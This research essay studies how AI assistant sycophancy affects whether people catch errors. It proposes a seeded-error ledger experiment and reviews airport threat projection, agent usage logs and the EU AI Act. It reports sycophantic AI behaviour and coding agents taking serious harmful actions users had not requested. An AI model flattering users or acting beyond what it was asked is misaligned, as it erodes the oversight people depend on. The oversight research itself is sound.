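| Detection rate split by checking | Trust to checking, and checking to missed errors | People choose what to check |
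| Agreement rate | None on its own | High whenever both sides are usually right |
| Switch fraction | Combined result | Treats good and bad switches alike |
| Overturned rate | Combined result | Low whenever the assistant is rarely wrong |
| Relative AI reliance and self-reliance | Combined result | Require a first judgement and leave out cases of initial agreement |
| Weight of advice | Combined result | Unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate |
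| Flip rate | Combined result | Can't show whether the influence was good or bad |
| Influence index | Combined result | Zero for an assistant that only repeats the user |
| Appropriate influence | Combined result | Gives no credit for a right answer held with steady confidence |

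## An experiment that isolates the effect of compliance

To find out whether compliance makes people defer, researchers would have to give them equally good work from assistants that behave differently.

### Published proposals and partial models

Ibrahim and colleagues recommend controlled studies with planted errors, in which researchers compare how often people rely on an assistant with how often it is right, and record whether people verify its answers. They also suggest tracking reliance through a whole session, because an early suggestion may shape decisions much later. Their proposal covers over-reliance in general. They name sycophancy as a possible cause but don't explain how to vary it while keeping everything else the same.

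*Looks Fine to Me* includes interview questions about times when people did little checking. The questions cover what an observer might notice when someone is really evaluating an AI's output, and when a reminder to check would be most useful. Interviews can't show that compliance reduces checking, but they could help researchers decide which signs of checking to record.

Some experiments have already tried to vary an assistant's agreement without varying its friendliness. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared an assistant that supported people's views with a neutral one and, in two of its studies, one that challenged them. All three had identical instructions on tone and style. But the research was about people's social lives, not their ability to catch errors.

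Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured error detection by planting errors in some of an AI's explanations of moral judgements. They separately randomised whether each explanation sounded hedged, neutral or confident. Each of 800 people saw one explanation. People were less likely to report an error when the explanation sounded confident, although tone barely affected their trust or their agreement with the AI. The design is a good model for varying manner separately from content, but it varied confidence rather than compliance. The main estimate also pools flawed and sound explanations, so it can't show whether a confident tone made people worse at spotting errors or just less willing to report them.

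The design below combines parts of these and other studies, but none of them proposes the whole design. The numbers in it are illustrative.

### Keeping the work the same

The main difficulty is that a more compliant model usually gives different answers. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research in which models tuned to be warm became more sycophantic and less reliable. Suppose a compliant assistant gets 12% of refund ledgers wrong and one that objects gets 6% wrong. If reviewers catch 70% of the errors in both cases, the finance director receives errors in 3.6% of the compliant assistant's ledgers and 1.8% of the other's, even though the reviewers are equally vigilant. The difference in accuracy could also hide a harmful effect of compliance, because people who see more errors may become more suspicious.

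An experiment can avoid this problem by preparing the assistant's work in advance and varying only what the assistant says around it. Yazan and colleagues did something similar in their study of warm chatbots. They sampled a neutral chatbot's answers until they had a right and a wrong one for each question, then had the warm chatbot rewrite those answers instead of producing its own. Each question came with the right answer for some participants and the wrong one for others, so a question's difficulty couldn't be mistaken for the effect of a wrong answer. However, participants could keep chatting with the chatbot, which generated its later replies live.

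In the proposed experiment, each participant plays the retail analyst. They receive a file of refunds and a ledger with a total, which they approve or reject. Before the study begins, the researchers use a program to generate a correct and a flawed version of each ledger. Some flaws are mistakes by the assistant, such as counting a refund twice. Others begin with the participant, whose written brief says that a blank currency usually means dollars. The refund file always contains the information that would expose the flaw.

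The supposedly sound ledgers need careful checking too. In the study by Park, Deng and colleagues, 3.3% of the explanations contained an unintended error. At that rate, 190 supposedly sound ledgers would contain about six unintended errors, and a participant who caught one would be scored as raising a false alarm. That would matter a great deal in a test with only ten seeded errors. The researchers should also pilot the seeded errors, because some types are much easier to find than others. People in that study reported an error in 69.0% of the explanations that contradicted themselves, 39.4% of those that left out a step and 15.5% of those with no error.

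Before each ledger, the participant also chooses how to draw an accompanying chart, for example by week or by shop, so that the assistant has something to agree with or object to. This choice doesn't affect the total. Whether the assistant agrees or objects, it draws the chart as told and delivers the ledger that the researchers prepared.

### Separating agreement from the absence of objections

The experiment needs four versions of the assistant to separate the effects of a compliant assistant's endorsements from the effects of its lack of objections. Sun similarly used four chatbots to separate the effects of compliments from those of agreement.

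| | Never objects | Objects to one choice in five |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses choices | Calls every choice a good one (the compliant assistant) | Calls most choices good and gives a reason against the rest |
| Doesn't endorse choices | Confirms every choice without comment | Confirms most choices without comment and gives a reason against the rest |

All four use the same plain tone, without praise for the person, emojis or sympathy, and their messages are about the same length. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, the warm answers added a greeting and a closing offer of help, so the versions differed in length as well as warmth.

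An objection also interrupts the participant, which might be enough to make them more careful. The assistants that never object should therefore pause equally often, for example by announcing that the chart is ready and then waiting for the participant to click. If objections still affect how carefully participants check, the interruption alone can't explain the effect.

If an assistant objected only to charts, participants would soon learn that its objections were unimportant. The objecting assistants should therefore also point out the flaw in a few extra flawed ledgers. The researchers need to score these ledgers separately, because the warning reveals the flaw. The main score covers only flaws that none of the assistants mention, so it measures how vigilant people remain without a warning.

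Both scores are needed to judge whether objections help overall, because warnings can make people less vigilant and still reduce the number of flaws that get through, as the earlier comparison of silent and objecting assistants showed.

A fifth group works without an AI assistant. These participants review the same ledgers, but see no messages and aren't told who or what prepared the work. Their results show how easy the errors are to find. If the four groups with an assistant all catch about the same number of errors, but fewer than this group, the cause is probably ordinary automation bias and not compliance.

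Researchers could also add a group that uses an ordinary commercial assistant. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* likewise compared specially designed feedback with feedback from an unmodified model in an experiment with 557 people. Here, the ledgers would stay the same, but the commercial assistant would write the accompanying messages. This would show whether a real product's effect on people is closer to that of the compliant version or the objecting ones.

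### Several sessions and a late serious error

Trust takes time to build, so participants review 200 ledgers over five weekly sessions. Two ledgers in each session, ten in total, contain a flaw that no assistant mentions. The ledgers with warnings are in addition to these.

First impressions of an AI could influence how people check its later work. *Bias in the Loop* tested this with 2,784 people who checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' emissions reports. The AI's first three sets of figures were all correct for some people and all contained errors for others. In the proposed experiment, the first ten ledgers are sound for everyone, just as the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues opened with ten correct suggestions. Each participant then gets the remaining ledgers in a different random order, to avoid the order effects that Schlicker and colleagues could not rule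 out.

Near the end of the fifth session, the assistant's work includes one serious and obvious error, such as a £480 refund entered as £48,000. This tests whether people still notice such an error after a long run of mostly good work. Anthropic used the same idea in its test of Claude Code, where the dangerous command was only displayed as text and approving it did nothing. Participants knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Anthropic used the result to support a change to its product, so an independent repeat would be useful.

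In a final session, everyone checks ledgers without an assistant, and the researchers compare the results with those of a similar test taken before the first session. The groups that had an assistant will probably improve less than the group that practised alone, though they are unlikely to actually lose skill after a few hours of work. A difference between the groups that used the four assistants would be more interesting, because it would suggest that an assistant's conduct affects how much people learn.

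### What participants know

Participants know that the assistant can make mistakes, as most real users do, but they don't know how many ledgers contain errors or which ones. The staff who answer their questions shouldn't know which version of the assistant each participant has. When participants reject a ledger, they mark the row they think is wrong, so that a lucky rejection doesn't count as catching the error.

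#### Manipulation checks

The researchers also need a manipulation check to confirm that the assistants come across as intended. In *Tell Me Why, When, and How* (2026), a study of 140 older adults, people shown two responses side by side could tell which was more agreeable 97% of the time. The AI's agreeableness also made a significant difference to scores on a questionnaire about reliance. For the ledger experiment, separate judges should be able to tell which assistant endorses and which objects, but rate all four as equally clear and competent.

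Each participant sees only one assistant and may not notice how it behaves. Most students in the debugging study by Bo and colleagues didn't. The researchers should keep participants who don't notice in the analysis, because an influence that people are unaware of may be the most harmful kind. The neutral version may also be less neutral than intended. Yazan and colleagues found that people rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth, but still gave the neutral one 4.78.

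Questionnaires can't replace a record of what people did. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) had 2,800 people discuss a personal dispute with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot was sycophantic, and some also read about the harm this can do. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but did not reduce its influence on them.

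#### Debriefing

That finding also matters for debriefing, when the researchers explain what the study was about. If a warning during the conversation didn't reduce the chatbot's influence, an explanation afterwards may not undo it either. Participants should therefore see each error they missed and how the refund file would have exposed it. Before revealing anything, the researchers should ask whether participants noticed anything unusual, first in general and then about errors. The debriefing should wait until the whole study is over, in case people tell others who haven't finished.

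#### Payment

Payment affects whether checking is worthwhile for participants. Suppose their time is worth $20 an hour and a careful check takes three minutes, so each check costs them $1 of their time. If a check finds 80% of flaws and 5% of ledgers are flawed, checking is worthwhile only if the bonus for catching an error is more than $25, because 0.05 × 0.80 × $25 is $1. At that rate, a participant who catches seven errors would earn $175 in bonuses, more than most online studies pay in total.

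Most experiments offer far less. Yazan and colleagues paid £12.50 an hour plus 10 pence per question as a reward for accuracy, so the reward for a question equalled about 29 seconds' pay. People in such studies may skip checks because the reward is too small, regardless of how the assistant behaves. A larger bonus for each error caught would help, but the experiment must also deduct money for each sound ledger rejected, or people could earn the most by rejecting everything.

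#### Preregistration

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and the planned analysis before collecting the data. This stops researchers from trying many comparisons and reporting only the favourable ones. With five groups, five sessions and a dozen possible scores, some differences would appear by chance. The researchers should therefore choose one main comparison in advance, such as the difference in detection rate between the compliant assistant and the one that objects without endorsing.

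Researchers should also say in advance whom they will exclude, because ordinary quality rules can remove the participants who rely most on the assistant. Yazan and colleagues excluded 32 of their 231 participants under several rules. One rule removed people who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in less than five minutes. These people may have been careless, or they may have been the clearest cases of over-reliance. A study of oversight should keep them in its main analysis and report separately how the results change without them.

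### How many people the experiment needs

Suppose that reviewers catch 70% of flaws with one assistant and 60% with another. The researchers want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding this difference if it is real, at the usual 5% significance level. If every observation were independent, the number needed in each group would be

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.40) ÷ (0.70 − 0.60)² ≈ 353

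The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The middle part reflects how much results vary by chance, and the last part is the squared difference between the groups.

Ten errors reviewed by one person are not ten independent observations, because a careful person tends to catch most of them and a careless person tends to miss most of them. If the correlation between results from the same person is 0.2, the researchers need to multiply the number of observations by

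1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8

That makes about 989 observations per group, or 99 people with ten errors each. Five groups need 495 people.

Giving each person more errors doesn't help much. If only 5% of ledgers are flawed, it also requires a lot more reviewing.

| Seeded errors per person | People per group | Ledgers per person | Ledgers reviewed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 127 | 100 | 12,700 |
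| 10 | 99 | 200 | 19,800 |
| 20 | 85 | 400 | 34,000 |

Using more people for less time is therefore cheaper, but it leaves less time for trust to build.

Keeping flawed ledgers realistically rare makes the experiment expensive. If each ledger takes two minutes on average, 200 ledgers take 6 hours and 40 minutes. At $20 an hour, roughly what Naveed and Fain offered their participants, that comes to $133 per person and $66,000 for all five groups, before bonuses and the extra tests. If a quarter of the ledgers were flawed, each person would need to review only 40, and the total would fall to $13,200. But people who find an error in every fourth ledger are unlikely to trust the assistant much, so the cheaper experiment could miss the effect of compliance.

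Recchia and colleagues describe a similar problem in research on scalable oversight. Researchers often assign an AI to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. This even split gives them equally good data on both, but it can't reveal the bias that comes from knowing the AI is usually right.

With 99 people per group, the researchers can compare two of the assistants. To test the effect of objections in general, they can combine the two groups whose assistants object and compare them with the two whose assistants don't, which lets them detect a difference of about 7 points. They need about 198 people per group, twice as many, to detect a 10-point difference in the effect of objections between assistants that also endorse choices and assistants that don't.

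The late serious error provides only one observation per person, so with 99 people per group, the experiment can reliably detect only a difference of about 20 points between two assistants on that error. Detecting a smaller difference would probably require a separate study in which many more people each do less work.

### What the possible results would mean

Suppose people using an assistant that raises objections but gives no endorsements catch 70% of the flaws it doesn't mention and wrongly reject 10% of sound ledgers. If people using the compliant assistant catch only 60% of unmentioned flaws, the interpretation of that difference depends on how often they wrongly reject sound ledgers.

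| Result | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objecting assistant | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Compliant assistant, lower detection only | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Compliant assistant, criterion shift only | 60% | 6% | 1.81 | 0.65 |

If only detection falls, people using the compliant assistant have become worse at telling flawed ledgers from sound ones. The record of checks can help explain why. If they opened the refund file less often and their trust had also risen, that would support the claimed link from trust to checking. Reminders to check would probably do little good if people opened the file just as often but overlooked the evidence.

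If only the criterion shifts, people have become more reluctant to reject work, which may not be harmful. Out of 1,000 ledgers, 50 of them flawed, these people would miss five more flaws but wrongly reject 38 fewer sound ledgers. They would do worse overall only if a missed flaw did more than about 7.6 times as much harm as a needless rejection. Clearer rules about when to reject a ledger might solve the problem without changing the assistant.

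The groups might also start out equal and diverge over time. If both caught 70% of the errors in the first session, but in the fifth the group with the compliant assistant caught 50% and the other group 68%, a one-hour study would have missed the effect. Such a decline would fit the idea that compliance gradually builds too much trust, especially if trust rose before checking fell. If every group declined equally, tiredness or ordinary complacency would be a better explanation. Each session includes only two errors per person, so the experiment could reliably detect a gap in a single session only if it was about 15 points or more.

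Finding no difference would be informative only if the estimate were precise. With 99 people per group and equal detection rates, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 7 percentage points either side of zero. Narrowing that to 5 points would take about twice as many people. Even a precise result would apply only to vigilance, and the separate score would show whether missing warnings let more errors through.

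Comparing all four assistants shows which part of compliance matters. If people miss more errors with both endorsing versions, the endorsements are the likely cause, and a company could remove them without making its assistant more argumentative. If people miss more errors with both versions that never object, objections probably help people stay alert. If they miss more errors with the versions that do object, that would suggest they treat those assistants' silence as approval.

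Faster checking and higher confidence are not, on their own, evidence of worse oversight. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display for reviewing an AI agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. If a compliant assistant had the same effect, its users would save time without missing more errors, though their extra confidence would be unjustified.

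### Threats to the conclusions

Keeping the work identical isolates the effect of conduct, but in real life the quality of the work also differs between assistants. If compliant assistants make more mistakes, switching to one would harm users more than this experiment suggests. Researchers would need to measure the assistants' accuracy separately and combine the two results.

The task is also artificial. People may care much less about agreement on how to draw a chart than about approval of their business plan, so the experiment could underestimate the effect of endorsement. Because the assistant's messages are fixed, it can't answer a participant who asks whether it is sure about the total. Cheng and colleagues dealt with a similar trade-off by using both written replies and live conversations. A smaller follow-up with a live assistant and real work would show whether the results carry over,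 although the assistant's accuracy would be harder to control.

People who know they are in a study may expect errors and check more than they would at work. This would probably raise detection in every group and could hide a difference between them. Asking after every ledger whether it contains an error, as Park, Deng and colleagues did with their explanations, makes this worse, so participants in the ledger experiment only approve or reject each ledger, as they would at work. Still, people don't always check carefully when they know they are being observed. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands.

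Some participants will drop out over the five weeks, and the dropout rate may differ between groups. If impatient people leave because an assistant keeps objecting, those who remain with it will look more careful, even if the objections had no effect on them. Recchia and colleagues lost only three of the first 70 people in a study that lasted several weeks, perhaps because everyone had already completed a short version of the task. The ledger experiment could also start with a short version, and its main analysis should include every session that people completed before leaving.

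Finally, the results may soon be out of date. Yazan and colleagues planned to use questions that two AI models had recently answered badly, but found that newer models could answer most of them. After the experiment, the correct answer to one of the replacement questions changed. Publication can also be slow. Schlicker and colleagues finished collecting data in May 2024 but did not publish the study until November 2026.

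Because the ledgers are prepared in advance, other researchers can repeat the experiment with the same ones even after a company updates its model. But the participants will have changed. Someone who has used a nearly faultless assistant for a year may check less from the first session, whatever the assistant says. The seeded errors may also start to look like mistakes no current assistant would make. Repeats should therefore use some of the original ledgers, to show how people have changed, and some with errors that current assistants make.

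## Measuring oversight in everyday use

Few employers will run a five-week experiment on their staff, but they can borrow its most useful part by planting known errors in ordinary work. This directly measures whether reviewers catch mistakes, though it takes effort and carries some risk. Many employers also have months of usage records showing what people approved, changed and undid. These records are easy to collect, but they rarely show whether an approval was deserved.

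### Fictitious threats in airport baggage

Airports have used seeded errors for more than two decades. Security officers search X-ray images of bags for guns, knives and bombs, which almost never appear. A system called threat image projection occasionally adds a fake one to the image. For cabin bags, it places a prerecorded image of a threat at a random position in the image of a passenger's bag. For hold luggage, it can show a whole bag that doesn't exist. The system records whether the officer reports the threat, then reveals that it was a test. If the bag is real, the officer can look at its image again without the fake threat.

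Projecting threats also affects the behaviour it measures. Officers miss more threats when threats are rare, just as reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare. Projection should counteract this by making threats seem more common, so an airport can't assume that its officers would do equally well without it.

Scoring individual officers is harder than scoring a whole airport. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling a large amount of data and using a large library of images that represents the items officers need to find. Some items are much harder to spot than others because of their angle, the objects covering them or the clutter in the bag. By chance alone, an officer who catches 80% of threats in the long run could easily score from 64% to 96% on a sample of 25, and from 76% to 84% on a sample of 400.

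Some projected images also look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger studied this problem with security officers and images from an international airport. If officers spot 30% of the projected threats because they look fake, and catch half of the rest, they score 65% but would catch only 50% of similar real threats.

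### Seeding errors in an assistant's work

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes the same method for AI agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call the planted errors "canaries" and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests a similar test for agents that need human approval, in which reviewers would receive some materially wrong proposals and the system would block the actions before they took effect. If reviewers approve these proposals as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than under the company's policy.

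The retailer in the refund example could seed errors in either of the ways airports do. It could alter a real ledger, for instance by counting one refund twice, or add a fictitious ledger for a week of refunds that never happened. A fictitious ledger is safer because nobody is waiting for the result, but it looks less natural, and the analyst may notice that the shops and customers are unfamiliar.

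An altered ledger must never reach the finance director, even if the analyst approves it. The system should therefore store the original separately and block the altered copy from leaving the review screen. It should reveal the test as soon as the analyst decides, before they remember a false total or email shops about a doubled refund that appears only in the altered copy. The analyst then has to review the original, which may contain a real error. Only fictitious cases are safe enough in settings such as emergency medicine, where even a short delay could hurt someone.

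Mistakes that the assistant really made, and that somebody caught, are a good source of realistic errors. They are probably easier than average, though, because the collection leaves out every mistake that nobody noticed. This affects any estimate of how many real errors get through:

estimated real errors = real errors caught ÷ detection rate for seeded errors

If reviewers catch 70% of seeded errors and also find 14 real ones, dividing 14 by 0.7 gives an estimated 20 real errors, of which reviewers missed 6. But if real errors are harder to spot and reviewers catch only half of them, there were 28, and reviewers missed 14.

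Seeding errors into a small share of the work can be enough to measure how well a team catches them. Suppose 20 reviewers each check 50 outputs a week, and 1% of the outputs contain a seeded error. Over a year the team sees 520 seeded errors. If it catches 70% of them, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. Each reviewer sees only 26, so the margin for an individual is about 18 points, which is too wide for ranking staff.

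Compliance matters most when the user's own instruction is wrong, and errors seeded in the assistant's output don't test that case. To test it, the retailer would have to mislead the analyst about the currency, as the brief in the proposed experiment does. That is much harder to justify with employees doing real work. A fictitious task containing a colleague's mistaken instruction would come closer to testing it, although people may be quicker to doubt a colleague's assumption than their own.

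### What usage records can show

Software already records much of what people do with an assistant's output, but each record has at least one explanation unrelated to careless review.

| Change in the records | What it suggests about oversight | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More approvals | People have stopped reading | The work has improved |
| Shorter reviews | People are skimming | Reviewers are more practised, or the work is simpler |
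| Fewer edits | People accept drafts unread | Drafts need fewer changes |
| Fewer later reversals | Reviewers catch more errors | Nobody notices the errors that got through |
| Fewer interruptions | Nobody is watching | Less goes wrong |

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest combining records to narrow down the explanations. For example, review time should rise when an agent's work becomes more complex, and reviewers should ask for more information when the stakes rise. If neither happens, people may have stopped paying attention.

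*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a decline among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that AI agents proposed to open-source software. The data cover 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in people's first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their last tenth. In the same projects, approval of changes written by humans fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything.

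Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, because reviewers who find fewer problems have less to comment on, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. Approval rates followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the date, which counts against a general improvement in the agents as the cause. However, approval may also have risen with experience because reviewers learned which tasks an agent does well.

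The study also shows that review time can be misleading. The median time from an agent's submission to the review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that was probably waiting, so the time spent reading may have risen or fallen.

Usage logs are more useful alongside a separate measure of output quality. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from developers who agreed to share their logs. When the agent wrote nearly all of the final code, 65% of what it produced ended up in the project, compared with 56% when the developer and the agent both wrote some. The researchers note that either better output or less scrutiny could explain the difference.

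An automated security scan of the changes found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote practically everything, 0.15 when both wrote some and 0.12 when the human wrote everything. Better code is therefore a less likely reason for the higher acceptance, at least in terms of security. However, the developers may have used the agent alone on different kinds of project, so these results don't prove that they reviewed less carefully.

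### How coding-agent users change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience, all of whom signed up after September 19, 2025. A turn here is the work the agent does between one user message and the next.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions where the agent runs with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
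| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

The 40% figure is for people with about 750 sessions. To have had that many sessions by the time Anthropic published the data in February 2026, they must have averaged about five a day. They may have differed from other users from the start, so the comparison doesn't show how a typical user changes.

More recent figures cover all users together. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts, and that 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. As of June, 49.5% of people using the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

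These numbers partly reflect Anthropic's default settings. Claude Code used to ask for approval unless the user changed the setting, so some of the rise in automatic approval with experience may come from users learning they could change it. In August, auto mode and its automated check became the default on several plans, so a higher rate of automatic approval since then is weak evidence of users' trust.

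#### Neglect or watching the whole

Users who approve each step have little need to interrupt the agent, because they can refuse its next action. Once they switch to automatic approval, they have to interrupt to stop the agent midway. Anthropic therefore interprets the increases in automatic approval and interruptions as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

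This can be a sensible way to supervise, because each command in a bad plan may look harmless, and a person who isn't clicking through prompts has more attention left for the plan. It would also avoid much of the approval fatigue from frequent prompts.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that in about 400,000 sessions, people made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction from a user who seemed to be an expert led to about 12 agent actions, compared with five for a novice, and the experts' sessions succeeded more often. But a model rated expertise partly by whether users corrected Claude and what they asked it to verify, and the evidence of success included users' own approval. The study therefore can't show that people who delegate more also catch more errors.

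Interruptions aren't always a sign of oversight. In Anthropic's data, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

Counting only interruptions misses most corrections. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted agents in 4.5% of turns, but corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7%. Those rates were similar whether the agent wrote all the code or only some of it, so users who delegated all the coding were not entirely passive.

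Even an accurate interruption rate can't distinguish good supervision from bad. Suppose 9% of an agent's turns go wrong. A user who interrupts 60% of the bad turns and 4% of the good ones interrupts about 9% of all turns. A user who interrupts 9% of turns at random has the same rate but stops only 9% of the bad ones. To tell these users apart, a company needs to know which turns went wrong, either by having a sample graded independently or by seeding errors.

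Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use. A model judged that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Approving every step evidently didn't prevent serious harm. But users chose their own mode, perhaps to suit the project. The lower figure may also be due to auto mode's automated check, in which case it isn't evidence that people supervise better when they watch the session as a whole.

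### Updates as natural experiments

When a company makes its assistant less sycophantic, the change affects all users, whatever their habits. If some users get the update earlier than others, researchers can compare the two groups. For example, one group could get the update in March and the other in May, with both groups reviewing work that contains the same seeded errors in February and April.

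| | Detection rate in February | Detection rate in April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated in March | 60% | 68% | +8 points |
| Updated in May | 61% | 63% | +2 points |

The estimated effect is 8 − 2, or 6 percentage points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the update, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can partly test this assumption by checking whether the groups changed by similar amounts before March, and whether the second group improves after its own update in May.

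The main difficulty is that an update rarely changes only sycophancy. The new model may also be more accurate, faster or wordier. Seeded errors help because both groups face the same ones. But if the new model makes fewer real mistakes, people may check less, which could hide a benefit from the reduced sycophancy. As in the proposed experiment, the researchers should separately score any seeded error that the assistant points out.

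Publicity can change users' behaviour too. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, the change reached users within days and made the news. That left no comparable group still using the update, and many users had just read that ChatGPT flattered people.

Anthropic's staggered change of default in August 2026 could help researchers study automatic approval, but not sycophancy, because it didn't make Claude any less agreeable. On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, but it remained optional for large companies and for customers using Claude through other cloud services. Comparing these groups is difficult because individuals and large companies differ in many ways, and people who had already chosen a default could keep it. Anthropic also stopped charging users on the affected plans for the automated check, which gave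 them another reason to use it.

The timing of a study can mislead researchers even when the product hasn't changed. Between October 2025 and January 2026, Claude Code's longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that users' growing trust and ambition played a part. After mid-January these turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests that a rapid influx of new users and the end of holiday hobby projects may explain this. If Anthropic had released a less agreeable model that week, researchers might have wrongly concluded that it made users more cautious.

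A company can avoid many of these problems by choosing at random who gets an update first. Outsiders can't do this, so they depend on companies to run the comparison and publish the results.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk systems to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets an error-detection rate that overseers must meet or a test of their awareness.

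These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed them. They are now due to apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as hiring, education and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law covers.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the awareness rule will be hard to enforce. A provider could treat it as a duty to display a notice, and a court would struggle to establish what an overseer was aware of. Even a clear mistake doesn't prove automation bias, because one decision is rarely enough to reveal a bias. Re-creating the work as an experiment would usually cost too much, so they expect courts to rely on experts who review the conditions of oversight, including records of how quickly people made decisions.

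The AI Act mentions automation bias only in the duties of providers, who control the system's design and instructions. But deployers control workload, training and the working environment, which also affect automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that deployers should share the duty as far as they control the causes.

Awareness may not help much, since most people in one of Vicente and Matute's experiments knew that the AI made errors and still followed many of them. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, so a notice that has no effect should not satisfy it. They want the technical standards that will accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI. They describe testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias as a possible "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers would impose the cost on every high-risk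 system.

### Whether to require measured detection rates

An inspector can check a detection rate much more easily than a state of mind. Anthropic's testers had a formal chance to stop every dangerous command but missed most of them, so an inspector who knew only that a person had to approve each command would have learned almost nothing about how much protection this gave. Baggage screening shows that organisations can measure detection rates during real work, and they could also use the results to see whether training or a lighter workload had helped.

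A required pass mark would be easy to game, however. An employer could reach 90% by planting obvious errors or by encouraging reviewers to reject anything unusual. Laux and Ruschemeier raise a similar concern that measures against automation bias could lead people to reject too much good output and harm the people affected by the decisions. Any requirement should therefore include the false alarm rate, and someone other than the employer should choose, or at least approve, the planted errors.

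Reviewers may also learn to recognise seeded errors, for example because they always involve round numbers or arrive on Monday mornings. An organisation can check for this by showing independent judges a mixture of real and seeded errors and asking which are which. If the judges do better than chance, the seeded errors need replacing. Staff can know that tests occur without knowing when, and it is a benefit if this makes them check more carefully all the time.

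Privacy is a more serious objection. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Reviewers who fear for their jobs will concentrate on passing the tests. Individual scores are usually too imprecise to be fair, so an employer would lose little by deleting them and keeping only team totals. Totals don't protect reviewers in a team of two, however, because people can still guess who missed an error.

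Many high-risk decisions also have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system that selects four of ten men and three of ten women. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's fairness standard of 80%. A detection rate can't distinguish an overseer who accepts this result out of deference to the system from one who reasonably thinks that a difference of one person means little.

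The case for compulsory measurement is therefore strongest where people review a lot of work and the errors are clear, as with payments or data entry. Regulators could start by requiring organisations to report both rates for each team, without setting a pass mark until they know what good reviewers can achieve. For hiring and similar judgements, an organisation could instead give its staff fictitious applications and switch the system's recommendation at random. The flip rate would show how far the system sways staff, without putting a real applicant's chances at risk.
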